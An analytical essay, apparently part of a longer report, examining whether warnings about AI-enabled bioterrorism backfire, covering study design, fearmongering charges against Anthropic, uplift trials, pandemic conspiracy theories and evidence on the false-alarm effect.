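Such an experiment needs many participants because the estimate of the interaction combines the random error of four groups. When about half of each group says yes, the standard error of the interaction is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of people per group. The interaction must be about 2.8 times its standard error for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a 10-point interaction therefore takes about 784 people per group, or 3,136 in all, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 12,500 in all.

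Most of the existing samples would be too small. If researchers divided each of them into four equal groups and asked a yes-or-no question, these are the smallest interactions they could expect to detect:

| Sample | People | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Nisbet | 240 | 36 points |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | 25 points |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | 17 points |
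| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 | 16 points |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | 4,800 | 8 points |
| Hoes and Gilardi, all three | 10,800 | 5.4 points |

The choice of reminder would matter as much as the sample. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, researchers randomly gave women articles about COVID that varied in threat and efficacy. An article like that might revive fear of the virus and make a new warning more persuasive. An article about school closures and vaccine mandates seems more likely to revive resentment, which the argument depends on. Researchers could use both kinds of article, but they would need to recruit more people.

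The neutral article also needs to be chosen carefully. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which some AI experts read warnings about advanced technology while others read a baseline WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. That choice was reasonable in a study of extinction risk, but in a study of bioweapons it would give the control group a mild version of the warning.

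Researchers would also want to know who resented the COVID rules, but asking at the start would remind everyone of COVID, including the people who were supposed to get no reminder. They could ask in a separate survey some weeks earlier, which would also help them recruit people who resented the rules. If the reminder changes the message's effect by 10 points among the third of the public that resents the rules, and not at all among everyone else, the interaction in the whole sample is only about 3 points. Detecting the interaction would take about 28,000 people from the general public, but only 3,136 if all came from the resentful third.

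## Why some audiences read a warning as fearmongering or as a plot

The argument's fourth premise is that people who hear an AI-bioterror message conclude that the speaker is exaggerating for gain. Prominent critics of AI companies have made this accusation in public. Other people say that whoever warns of a pandemic is planning one. A company can answer the charge of exaggeration with evidence, at least in principle, but proof that the warning was accurate would deepen the suspicions of someone who believes in a plot.

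### What the charge of fearmongering asserts

Anyone who calls a speaker a fearmonger is claiming that the danger is smaller than the speaker says, that the speaker knows this or doesn't care, and that the speaker profits from the fear. Critics often prove one of these claims and assume the other two. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is failing will profit from the repair, but the roof may still be failing. A neighbor who tells her the whole house is about to fall down may be greatly exaggerating, but he isn't a fearmonger if he believes it and gains nothing.

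The claims also require different evidence. Checking whether AI companies exaggerate the danger of bioweapons means looking at what their systems can do. Internal messages might show bad faith, as might executives acting as if they didn't believe their own warnings. Whether the companies profit depends on their finances and the wording of the laws they support.

### The accusation against Anthropic

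David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the charge on October 14, 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He was answering a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, and he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening the government into adopting strict rules that Anthropic can easily follow and its competitors can't. He was talking about AI regulation in general, but the charge is easy to apply to bioweapon warnings, which are among the most frightening things AI companies say.

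Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later with a long statement about "inaccurate claims" regarding the company's policies. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei used the statement to agree with Vice President JD Vance that AI should do as much as possible for medicine and disease prevention and as little harm as possible. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys." Hoffman said his firm had invested in the company, so anyone who discounts interested speakers had reason to discount him too. Nolan adds that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to support a California law requiring more openness from leading laboratories. Both Sacks and Amodei could cite that support, Sacks as proof of his theory and Amodei as proof that he wants rules for his own company.

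Sacks had left his government post by August 2026, when he repeated the charge on the podcast he co-hosts. Kahn (2026) recounts the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Gavin Baker, an investor who also appeared, said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense." Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and worried that this was making business difficult for AI companies.

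Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading AI companies and favor smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced systems. He attributed the public's dislike of AI to "a crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

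The exemptions are easier to check than most claims about motives, because anyone can read the bills. They weaken the idea that Anthropic wants to regulate startups out of business, though it could still gain from a rule that hurts a large rival more. Kahn concedes that big companies probably find rules easier to follow, but points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Baker's complaint is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's. If frightening the public hurts AI companies, then Anthropic's warnings hurt Anthropic too, and they make sense as a business strategy only if its competitors suffer more or if it gains in some other way.

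None of this settles whether the danger is as great as Amodei says, because the dispute was mostly about who benefits from regulation.

In September 2026, Katelyn Jetelina, the epidemiologist who writes Your Local Epidemiologist, suggested a different way AI companies might gain from warnings. In an essay that Portside also published as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), she asked whether talk of AI threatening humanity was "a ploy to hype AI powers" before a company sells shares to the public. Kahn reports that Anthropic was preparing for a possible share sale as soon as that fall, and that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Warning that a system could help build a weapon implies that it is very capable, so the warning can also serve as an advertisement. Exemptions for small companies do not address this suspicion, because it doesn't depend on any law.

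Jetelina also wondered whether the alarm distracts from unpopular subjects such as the industry's wealth and its use of natural resources. She answered, "I don't know; it's probably somewhere in the middle of it all." Despite her doubts about the companies' motives, she spent the rest of the essay on what AI can and cannot do in biology.

Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of the June 2026 letter, because a law on DNA sellers would not burden any AI company's competitors.

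### Whether the danger is exaggerated

The most direct evidence on whether warnings are exaggerated concerns uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with an AI system than with other sources of help. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices. Some had help from mid-2025 AI systems, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group.

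If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five with only the internet. The result contradicts the claim that AI had already made such work easy for beginners, since about 95 percent of those who had AI still failed. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't measure uplift precisely. By a standard calculation from these figures, the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times that rate. AI could have doubled a beginner's chances and the trial might not have detected it. The AI systems tested were also more than a year old by the fall of 2026, and newer ones may help more.

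In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) had reached the much more worrying conclusion that three AI models from 2024 could already guide "motivated users" in developing biological weapons. They based this on conversations with the models, whose instructions they considered accurate. They also argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the hands-on skill that people supposedly cannot learn from a text.

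The disagreement is largely about whether accurate instructions are enough. They evidently were not enough for most of the novices in the trial. However, Brent and McKelvey were writing about motivated people, and someone determined to do harm could keep trying for years, much longer than a trial volunteer would. AI may give good advice that beginners usually fail to carry out, but that a few persistent people would follow successfully.

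Other specialists also take positions between alarm and dismissal. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, criticizes both the "doomers" who expect a virus that ends civilization and the biologists who think AI adds nothing. He believes that AI already helps moderately skilled people with some design work, but that it cannot invent a virus from nothing and that its users still need materials from suppliers. He thinks the most important tools for this work are specialized programs, not chatbots. If he is right, a trial of people using chatbots misses part of the danger, as would a law covering only chatbots. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a researcher who expects the two kinds of tool to merge as AI agents learn to run specialized programs for their users.

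*Transformer* also questions how many people want to carry out an attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This suggests that attacks are rare more for lack of motive than for lack of knowledge. Amodei, however, worries about people who would like to kill on a large scale but lack the ability. He thinks there may be many of them, and the good behavior of trained biologists is weak evidence about what they would do. *Transformer* concludes that the warnings rest on limited evidence and that experts disagree about how worried to be.

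The companies' own ratings are cautious and easy to misread. Anthropic called the stricter safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 "a precautionary decision," meaning that it could not rule out a danger, not that it had found one. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses the production of known chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat, along with its own measures against that threat. Skeptics may also object that the company is evaluating its own work. Still, safeguards that turn away paying customers are mild evidence that the company believes its warnings.

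Whether the danger is exaggerated therefore depends on the warning. The trial is consistent with the cautious wording of the June letter, but the headlines about AI making bioweapons "too easy" went well beyond the evidence, at least for beginners.

### The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

The five biological cases that impressed Simon Wain-Hobson, the critic of risky virology, come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published on September 10. It describes misuse that the company had stopped since the previous December in seven areas, including scams, surveillance and biology. According to McPhillips in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic counted biological misuse among the "most serious risks" of AI models. The users in the biological cases had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose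 of their research.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do. Anthropic did not claim to have caught anyone building a weapon. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's work on such threats, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation." Vaccine research can look much like weapons research, and the company had chosen to be overly cautious.

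Scientists disagreed about what the cases meant. According to the Greek site Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. Some researchers thought Anthropic had presented the cases too dramatically. In one case, scientists were looking for changes that would make a virus less harmful to mice, and another was part of a drug development program. The physician Céline Gounder took the opposite view. A section of Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, is headed "I am very, very worried," and she stresses that no law required the company to step in.

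The two camps were partly judging different things. Andersen looked at the experiments, while Wain-Hobson looked at the users' efforts to hide. The hiding could have been innocent. Anthropic blocks some regions entirely, so a scientist there would have to conceal his location to use Claude at all. Disguising his research as well is harder to explain, although he might do so if the safeguards kept refusing legitimate questions.

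Some of the exaggeration came from people with nothing obvious to gain. Jetelina introduced the five cases by writing that "some people are already trying to use AI to do harm," which Anthropic had not established. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* is also more definite than Klein was. A reader who saw only these versions and later learned of Andersen's objections might conclude that Anthropic had lied.

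The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified." The user had a point, since outsiders cannot investigate researchers whose names they don't know. But Anthropic would have risked ruining innocent scientists by naming them, and it could hardly publish dangerous conversations as proof. A company that responsibly withholds such evidence will be harder to believe.

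One post on X does not show how many people reacted this way. None of the polls and reports on these disputes measured how many Americans think AI companies exaggerate the danger of bioweapons, so the share of the audience that fits the fourth premise is unknown. But the public's low trust in business leaders makes the suspicion easy to imagine.

### Why an interested speaker can still be right

A speaker's interests affect how much a warning is worth as evidence, but they do not affect the danger itself. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will soon be a serious help to bioterrorists. She then hears a warning from one of three speakers, who differ only in how often they would raise the alarm over nothing. These invented figures show what she should believe afterward, according to the ordinary rules of probability:

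| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Her estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Company that gains somewhat from alarm | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Company that warns regardless | 90% | 90% | 20% |

Even if she is certain that the company would say the same thing whether or not it was true, her estimate stays at 20 percent. She has ignored the message, but it has not backfired. She would have good reason to become less worried only if her original estimate came partly from the company's earlier warnings and she now decided that those were worthless too.

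Some people may treat a suspicious motive as proof that a claim is false. But Wain-Hobson believed Anthropic's report despite the company's rapidly growing revenue, and in the Oxford experiment the article that readers found least credible still worried them most.

Readers who doubt a speaker with a stake in the matter do best to look for someone who has no stake or the opposite one. Sayash Kapoor had built a reputation on deflating claims about AI, so his signature on the June letter counts for more than an AI executive's would. The RAND researchers do not sell AI models. Regulatory capture and share prices do not explain why these people would warn about the danger, though that does not prove the danger is real.

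### From exaggeration to plot

Some people believe that those who warn of a catastrophe intend to cause it or to stage a fake one. They see a warning that comes true as evidence of guilt, and if nothing happens, they can say that the plotters have postponed their plan or that exposure stopped them. People who suspect only fearmongering, by contrast, think the catastrophe will probably not happen and will be surprised if it does.

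Realistic warnings are especially likely to make people suspect a plot. Organizations prepare for pandemics by asking officials how they would respond to an invented one, which has to be realistic for the officials to learn anything. Suspicious readers take that realism as a sign of inside knowledge. NTI recommends using fictional disasters and simulated newscasts to make biological risks vivid, and these could provoke the same suspicion.

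### Event 201, SPARS and Disease X

The best-known case is Event 201, an exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. People from business, government and public health practiced responding to a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million people. The first known COVID cases came to light in December. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) explains that the organizers said they were not making a prediction. They had good reason to choose a coronavirus, because two others, SARS and MERS, had recently caused outbreaks.

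The timing seems less remarkable alongside the other exercises. The same center ran one called Clade X in 2018, and no matching pandemic followed. People who connect Event 201 with COVID have picked out the exercise that happened to come just before an outbreak and forgotten the rest.

The word "planning" also causes confusion because it can mean preparing for an event or arranging one. In July 2026 Natural News, a site that promotes conspiracy theories, ran an article about old government emails under the headline *NIH Emails Show Years of Coordinated Pandemic Planning Before COVID-19* (2026). According to the article's own summary, the emails concern strategy for future pandemics, which is preparation, but the site filed the article under "conspiracy," "deception" and "Event 201."

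People can also mistake a document for a plan years after it was published. In 2017 the Johns Hopkins center published a scenario about a fictional coronavirus, SPARS, that breaks out in St. Paul, Minnesota, in 2025 and spreads around the world until 2028. The center wrote it to help health communicators practice, and it includes false rumors online and public reluctance to take a vaccine. In January 2024 a video on Instagram presented the document as proof that "they already have the pandemic planned." Science Feedback's *Johns Hopkins report on the 2025 SPARS pandemic isn’t evidence* points out that the scenario opens with a disclaimer that everything in it is fictional, and compares the accusation to blaming fire departments for fires because they hold fire drills.

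The same month, the head of the WHO and other health experts held a panel called "Preparing for Disease X" at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. The WHO had added Disease X to its list of priority diseases in 2018 as a placeholder for any dangerous disease nobody has yet identified. According to Science Feedback's *Disease X*, some people online claimed that a manmade pandemic was about to begin, while others said that the WHO and the Forum were spreading fear to gain control over national health policy. Joseph Mercola, an osteopath who had previously spread false health claims, predicted more pandemics, "manufactured using either fear and hype alone or an actual bioweapon."

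People could criticize the panel without believing in a plot. Garrett Wallace Brown of the University of Leeds and three co-authors accepted, in International Health Policies' *The World Economic Forum and the Deus Ex Machina of Disease-X*, that governments should prepare for pandemics, including worse ones than COVID. But they objected to a statement on the Forum's website that the WHO had warned of a disease causing 20 times as many deaths as COVID. They could not find any such warning.

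Brown and his co-authors tentatively traced the number to a British newspaper that seems to have divided 50 million deaths from the 1918 flu by 2.5 million from COVID. The official COVID toll was about 7 million, which would make the ratio about seven instead of 20. The Forum later removed the claim.

This comes closer to fearmongering than anything Sacks documented about Anthropic. The Forum published a wrong number without checking it properly. Brown and his co-authors also argue that drug companies, their investors and the WHO benefit when people feel a pandemic is urgent. They do not show that anyone inflated the number for that reason, so carelessness remains the likelier explanation. But people who already suspected the Forum now had an actual error to point to.

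Someone who believes in a plot can still want safeguards. David Crane's *Get Ready for Disease X* (2024), on file with the North Dakota legislature, calls the COVID crisis "man-made and planned," though Crane also writes that the virus escaped from a laboratory working in unsafe conditions, which sounds more like an accident. He wants governments to drastically restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, as do some biosecurity specialists who don't believe in a plot.

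### Hantavirus and AI-made viruses in 2026

The hantavirus outbreak on the MV Hondius revived these claims within days. Rothschild reports in *Hantavirus, Ebola and Our Dark New Era of Virus Conspiracy Theories* that Google searches for the virus rose from almost none on May 1, 2026, to their peak on May 6. That day, a user of Reddit's conspiracy forum claimed that someone was spreading the virus on purpose. The broadcaster Alex Jones did not mention the outbreak on his May 6 show, but on May 7 he took only minutes to call it a "COVID 2.0 fear mongering operation" by globalists.

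Other people took a 2022 Twitter post as proof of a plot. Somebody had predicted that corona would end in 2023 and hantavirus would come in 2026, and screenshots of the post fed talk of a "scripted pandemic," according to IBTimes UK's *Will There Be a HantaVirus Outbreak?*. So many people guess about the future online that a few were bound to be right by chance.

Hantavirus conspiracy theories spread quickly largely because of people who had built an audience during COVID. In The Straits Times' *The hantavirus outbreak is reviving Covid-era conspiracy theories*, John Gregory of NewsGuard, which tracks false stories, compared their method to Mad Libs, a word game in which players fill in the blanks of a ready-made text. He said they keep the story and insert the name of the new disease.

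The hantavirus outbreak was officially over by early July. Eastman (2026) wrote on a conservative blog, in *Hantavirus Outbreak Connected to Cruise Ship is Officially Over*, that it had followed a predictable course "despite early alarm and intense media coverage." Eastman was complaining that the alarm was excessive, and a reader can agree without suspecting that anyone planned the outbreak.

In October 2026, the website Health Impact News applied the ready-made story to AI. Its article *Is an AI False Flag Event being Planned* claims that unnamed planners want to revive a fake bird flu pandemic and make it believable with "fake AI capabilities." In its account, they would falsely tell the public that AI had become superintelligent and could produce deadly viruses. The article relies partly on another writer's account of Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, a former White House homeland security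 adviser who had written about how AI could lead to new bioweapons and how the government should respond. It presents her warning as a sign of what the planners intend. The site also describes AI as a financial bubble, which gives its readers a second reason to dismiss warnings about AI bioterror.

Other writers with similar suspicions consider the danger real. In Focal Points' *The Next Global Health Emergency Is Being Telegraphed Again by Bill Gates*, an administrator of the McCullough Foundation, which campaigns against COVID vaccines, describes an interview with Jones about Gates's warnings of AI bioterrorism. He accuses Gates of funding the technology and then warning the public about it. Natural News' *AI Is Now Engineering Pathogenic Proteins* (2026) warned that AI might threaten the whole human race. The experiment it opened with, in which researchers used AI to design viruses that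 infect bacteria, falls far short of showing such a threat.

These three outlets have much the same view of the COVID response, but one tells its readers that AI-made viruses are a hoax, another that they are a plan by Bill Gates, and the third that they threaten everyone alive. Only the hoax claim would make a reader less afraid of AI-made viruses. A reader who believes Gates is planning an attack may be terrified of one and still reject any safeguard he supports.

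### How many people believe it

View counts are a poor measure of how many people believe a claim. In the spring of 2020, a video called *Plandemic*, which suggested that the pandemic was planned, drew millions of views. By June, 71 percent of Americans had heard the theory that powerful people planned the outbreak, but only one in ten had watched any of the video, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 9,654 adults. *A look at the Americans who believe there is some truth* (Schaeffer, 2020) reports from the same survey that 20 percent considered the theory probably true and 5 percent definitely true. Thirty-four percent of Republicans saw some truth in it, compared with 18 percent of Democrats.

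A more recent poll, Rasmussen Reports' *Many Suspect COVID-19 Outbreak Was Not Accidental* (2026), found a much higher figure. In June 2026, 45 percent of 1,259 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that COVID was part of a secret elite plan to reduce the world's population, including 24 percent who thought it very likely. Fifty-nine percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely.

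Belief in a planned pandemic may have grown in six years, but we can't tell from the two polls by how much, because "somewhat likely" is a weaker commitment than "probably true" and the pollsters recruited people in different ways. The pollster's article also says that newly released documents "confirmed" people's suspicions, which is a reason to be careful with its questions. The 45 percent also looks high next to Verasight's *Do people believe hidden plots shape major events?* (2026), in which 30 percent of 1,000 adults polled in May 2026 agreed that hidden plots produce many important events. It would be odd if more people believed in one extreme plot than in plots generally, though a third of Verasight's respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree."

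Many more people believe that COVID came from a laboratory, which is a different claim:

| Belief about COVID | Poll | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| It came from a laboratory in China | YouGov, March 2023 | 66% |
| Someone made it in a laboratory and released it on purpose | YouGov, 2021 | 24% |
| Powerful people planned the outbreak | Pew, June 2020 | 25% |
| It was part of a secret elite plan to reduce population | Rasmussen, June 2026 | 45% |

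The share of people who say the virus was released on purpose depends heavily on which answers a poll offers. YouGov (2023) asked about deliberate release as a separate question, and two-thirds of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said it was definitely or probably true. Washington Examiner's *Most now believe China made virus* (2021) describes the earlier YouGov poll, which let people choose between a deliberate release, an accidental escape and other explanations. Only 24 percent chose deliberate release, and 18 percent chose the accidental escape of a laboratory-made virus. Some people who say the release was deliberate when asked only about that might well choose an accident if they had the option.

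People who blame the Chinese government for releasing the virus have no reason to suspect an AI company or a former Army secretary of planning the next pandemic. Like readers who blame virologists for COVID, they may even find an AI-bioterror message easier to accept. None of these pollsters asked whether the people who warn about AI and bioweapons are planning an attack. The 5 percent who were certain in 2020 that powerful people had planned COVID are the most likely to believe that, and even they might disagree about whether to be afraid, as the three websites do.

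## Whether alarms that do not come true weaken later AI warnings

The argument's fifth premise is that listeners who think a speaker exaggerated will believe later AI warnings less. Repeated warnings with no attack could have the same result even among people who never suspect an AI company of lying, since they may still notice after a few years that no attack has come. Researchers call it the false-alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect, when people believe a warning less, or do less about it, because the event did not follow earlier warnings. Warning fatigue is different, since people can tire of warnings that all came true.

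### What counts as a false alarm

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By that standard, 74 percent of American tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). The standard treats a warning issued for good reason the same as one issued by mistake.

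Many people do care why an alarm did not come true. Trainor and colleagues asked 804 people what a false alarm is. Forty-one percent described a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened or changed course. Another 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. About 2 percent said false alarms do not exist.

The same distinction applies to AI and bioweapons. The 272 researchers whose estimate Axios reported put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 percent. If 2031 arrives without one, that will not prove them wrong, because they thought that outcome 88 percent likely.

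Precautions can also keep a warning from coming true. If a DNA company refuses a suspicious order and the customer gives up, nobody learns what the customer would have done with the DNA. The screening law that the June 2026 letter requested could work perfectly and still leave the public thinking the signatories had worried over nothing.

In the strict sense, a false alarm is a warning that the evidence did not justify when the speaker gave it. Years without an attack are not enough to show that a warning was false in this sense. Someone has to go back to the evidence, such as the laboratory trials of how much AI helps beginners.

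### How far belief should fall

To take an example with invented figures, suppose a listener hears alarms from a source she doesn't know well. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the source is calibrated, meaning that events follow its alarms as often as it claims, and a 30 percent chance that it is alarmist. An event follows 30 percent of a calibrated source's alarms but only 3 percent of an alarmist's.

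Three alarms then pass without an event. The chance of this is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, if the source is calibrated, and 0.97³, or about 91 percent, if it is alarmist. Multiplying each chance by her starting belief in that kind of source gives 0.7 × 0.343 = 0.240 and 0.3 × 0.913 = 0.274. Her belief that the source is calibrated therefore falls from 70 percent to 0.240 / (0.240 + 0.274), or about 47 percent.

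She has lost a third of her trust, but she still has reason to listen to the fourth alarm. She would now put the chance of an event after an alarm at 16 percent, down from 22 percent at the start.

The damage is much smaller if the source claims a lower probability. The right-hand column below compares a source that claims only a 5 percent chance with an alarmist whose alarms come true 0.5 percent of the time.

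| Her belief that the source is calibrated | Source claims 30% | Source claims 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 70% | 70% |
| After one alarm without an event | 63% | 69% |
| After two | 55% | 68% |
| After three | 47% | 67% |
| After a single alarm that an event follows | 96% | 96% |

About 21 failed alarms from the more modest source would lower her belief to 47 percent, but a single event raises it to 96 percent in either case. For the source that claims 30 percent, one event offsets about seven failures.

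A source that overclaims loses more trust when its warning does not come true. If someone is 70 percent confident in a source and takes it to be claiming a 90 percent chance of an event, one alarm without the event cuts her confidence to 19 percent. Readers who know the June letter only from its headlines may hold the signatories to a much stronger claim than they made.

She should also allow for prevention. If she knows that precautions stop half the events that would otherwise follow alarms from either kind of source, three alarms with no event leave her at 60 percent instead of 47. In practice, she would seldom know what share of events precautions had stopped.

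The calculation treats each alarm as a separate test, which is roughly right for tornado warnings. But a hundred articles about AI and bioweapons in one year are mostly about the same possible attack, so a year without an attack should count as about one test. A listener who counts every article as a separate test will lose trust much faster than she should.

### Tornadoes and icy roads

Researchers have studied the false-alarm effect most closely in tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal. This may be because people in those areas were more likely to ignore warnings,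 but casualty records do not show how anyone responded to a warning.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned people within a month of 17 storms or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, or any protective action at all.

The explanation is unclear, because people in those counties had hardly noticed the false alarms. Sixty-five percent of all respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, the actual rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. People's impressions also did not predict whether they acted, as they should have if people ignored warnings because they remembered earlier mistakes.

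Something else about the counties may therefore have caused the difference. The 804 interviews came from only 17 counties, so the comparison between counties with many false alarms and those with few is based on few cases. The response rate was 11 percent, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

A larger study found no such effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to protect themselves. Demuth, Lazrus and Morss describe the tornado research as mixed and cite another study in which false alarms did not affect people's intentions to take shelter.

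Researchers can control the number of false alarms in a laboratory but not in the field. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid off whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. When a computer advised participants according to this 20 percent rule, the best possible advice, 64 percent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

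The researchers then made the computer more or less cautious, which varied the share of false alarms from 53 to 68 percent. Participants made worse decisions at both ends of that range. At the low end, the computer avoided false alarms partly by failing to warn of nights that did freeze. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but telling them the chance of freezing made them follow it more often. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which describes a similar experiment, also finds that the cry-wolf effect is stronger for flat recommendations than for stated probabilities, because flat recommendations convey false certainty. The invented example implies the same for a source that seems to claim 90 percent.

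AI-bioterror warnings differ from tornado warnings in two ways, which have opposite effects on trust. A tornado warning sends people to the basement, and a needless trip is annoying. Most people who read a warning about DNA orders don't have to do anything, so they have less to resent if no attack follows. But about a quarter of tornado warnings come true, which gives forecasters regular chances to win back trust. No warning of an AI-made pandemic has come true, so the people who give them have had no such chances.

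### Swine flu in 1976 and 2009

Swine flu broke out at an American military base in early 1976, and health officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. By the end of the year some 40 million of about 200 million Americans had received the vaccine, but no pandemic had appeared. According to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with the physician Harvey Fineberg, the credibility of public health suffered.

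In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt criticize David Sencer, who directed the CDC during the campaign, for concentrating on the worst case. Nearly all the experts had told him that a pandemic was less likely than not, but he warned his superiors of a strong possibility and proudly refused to put a number on it. Without a number, the public could not tell a sensible precaution against an unlikely disaster from a failed prediction.

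In a chapter called *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg quote a television network's science reporter, who said that journalists had regarded the CDC as almost the last federal agency above suspicion, but "Now CDC's lost its innocence." They expected the damage to last for some years and to fall less on the agency itself than on new proposals in preventive medicine, which people would "almost surely" dismiss as crying wolf.

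This case does not isolate the false-alarm effect well, because officials also stopped using the vaccine after linking it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyzes people and sometimes kills them. Some Americans may have lost trust because of the injuries rather than because the pandemic never came. The evidence of lost credibility also rests mostly on the judgment of two careful observers and the people they interviewed. Any trust the public lost in the CDC seems to have returned before COVID, since Americans widely trusted the agency when that pandemic began.

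A different swine flu, H1N1, spread around the world in 2009. The WHO declared a pandemic that June, but the disease turned out milder than many had feared. IP-Watch (2010) reported that critics accused the WHO of removing references to severity from its guidelines in April 2009, which the WHO denied. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly endorsed a report criticizing the response, and BMJ articles raised questions about advisers' links to drug companies, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO pandemic review wraps up second meeting*.

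Fineberg chaired the outside committee that reviewed the WHO's conduct. CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011) reports that the committee rejected the charge that the WHO had overstated the threat. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Fourth IHR Review Committee* (2011) reproduces its finding of no evidence that commercial interests influenced the WHO's decisions. But according to AP (2011), the committee also called the definition of a pandemic "needlessly complex," objected to keeping the advisers' names secret and said the WHO had not managed conflicts of interest well. ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, recounts that the World Health Assembly adopted the final report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), in May 2011.

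The two sides could disagree about whether H1N1 was a false alarm because they were judging different claims. The virus did spread around the world, but many listeners had taken "pandemic" to mean that it would also be very deadly. Warnings about AI and bioweapons are open to the same dispute. If police caught someone who had asked a chatbot for help with a small, hopeless plot, an AI company could say its warning had come true. A critic could reply that the company had warned of a pandemic, which this plot could not have caused.

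### Climate forecasts that expired

With forecasts of climate apocalypse, as with AI-bioterror messages, listeners have no earlier successes to weigh against the failures. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed 79 such forecasts, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 forecasts were wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary of their work. Many of the forecasters admitted no uncertainty about the date.

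Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mention uncertainty get less attention online, and that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than others do. The public therefore tends to hear the most confident forecasts from the least qualified forecasters. Labroots (2021) reports that Rode thinks repeated failures can undermine trust in "the underlying science." He may well be right, but a count of failed forecasts doesn't measure anyone's trust. The 79 forecasts were also chosen because they were extreme, so their record is weak evidence about ordinary climate science.

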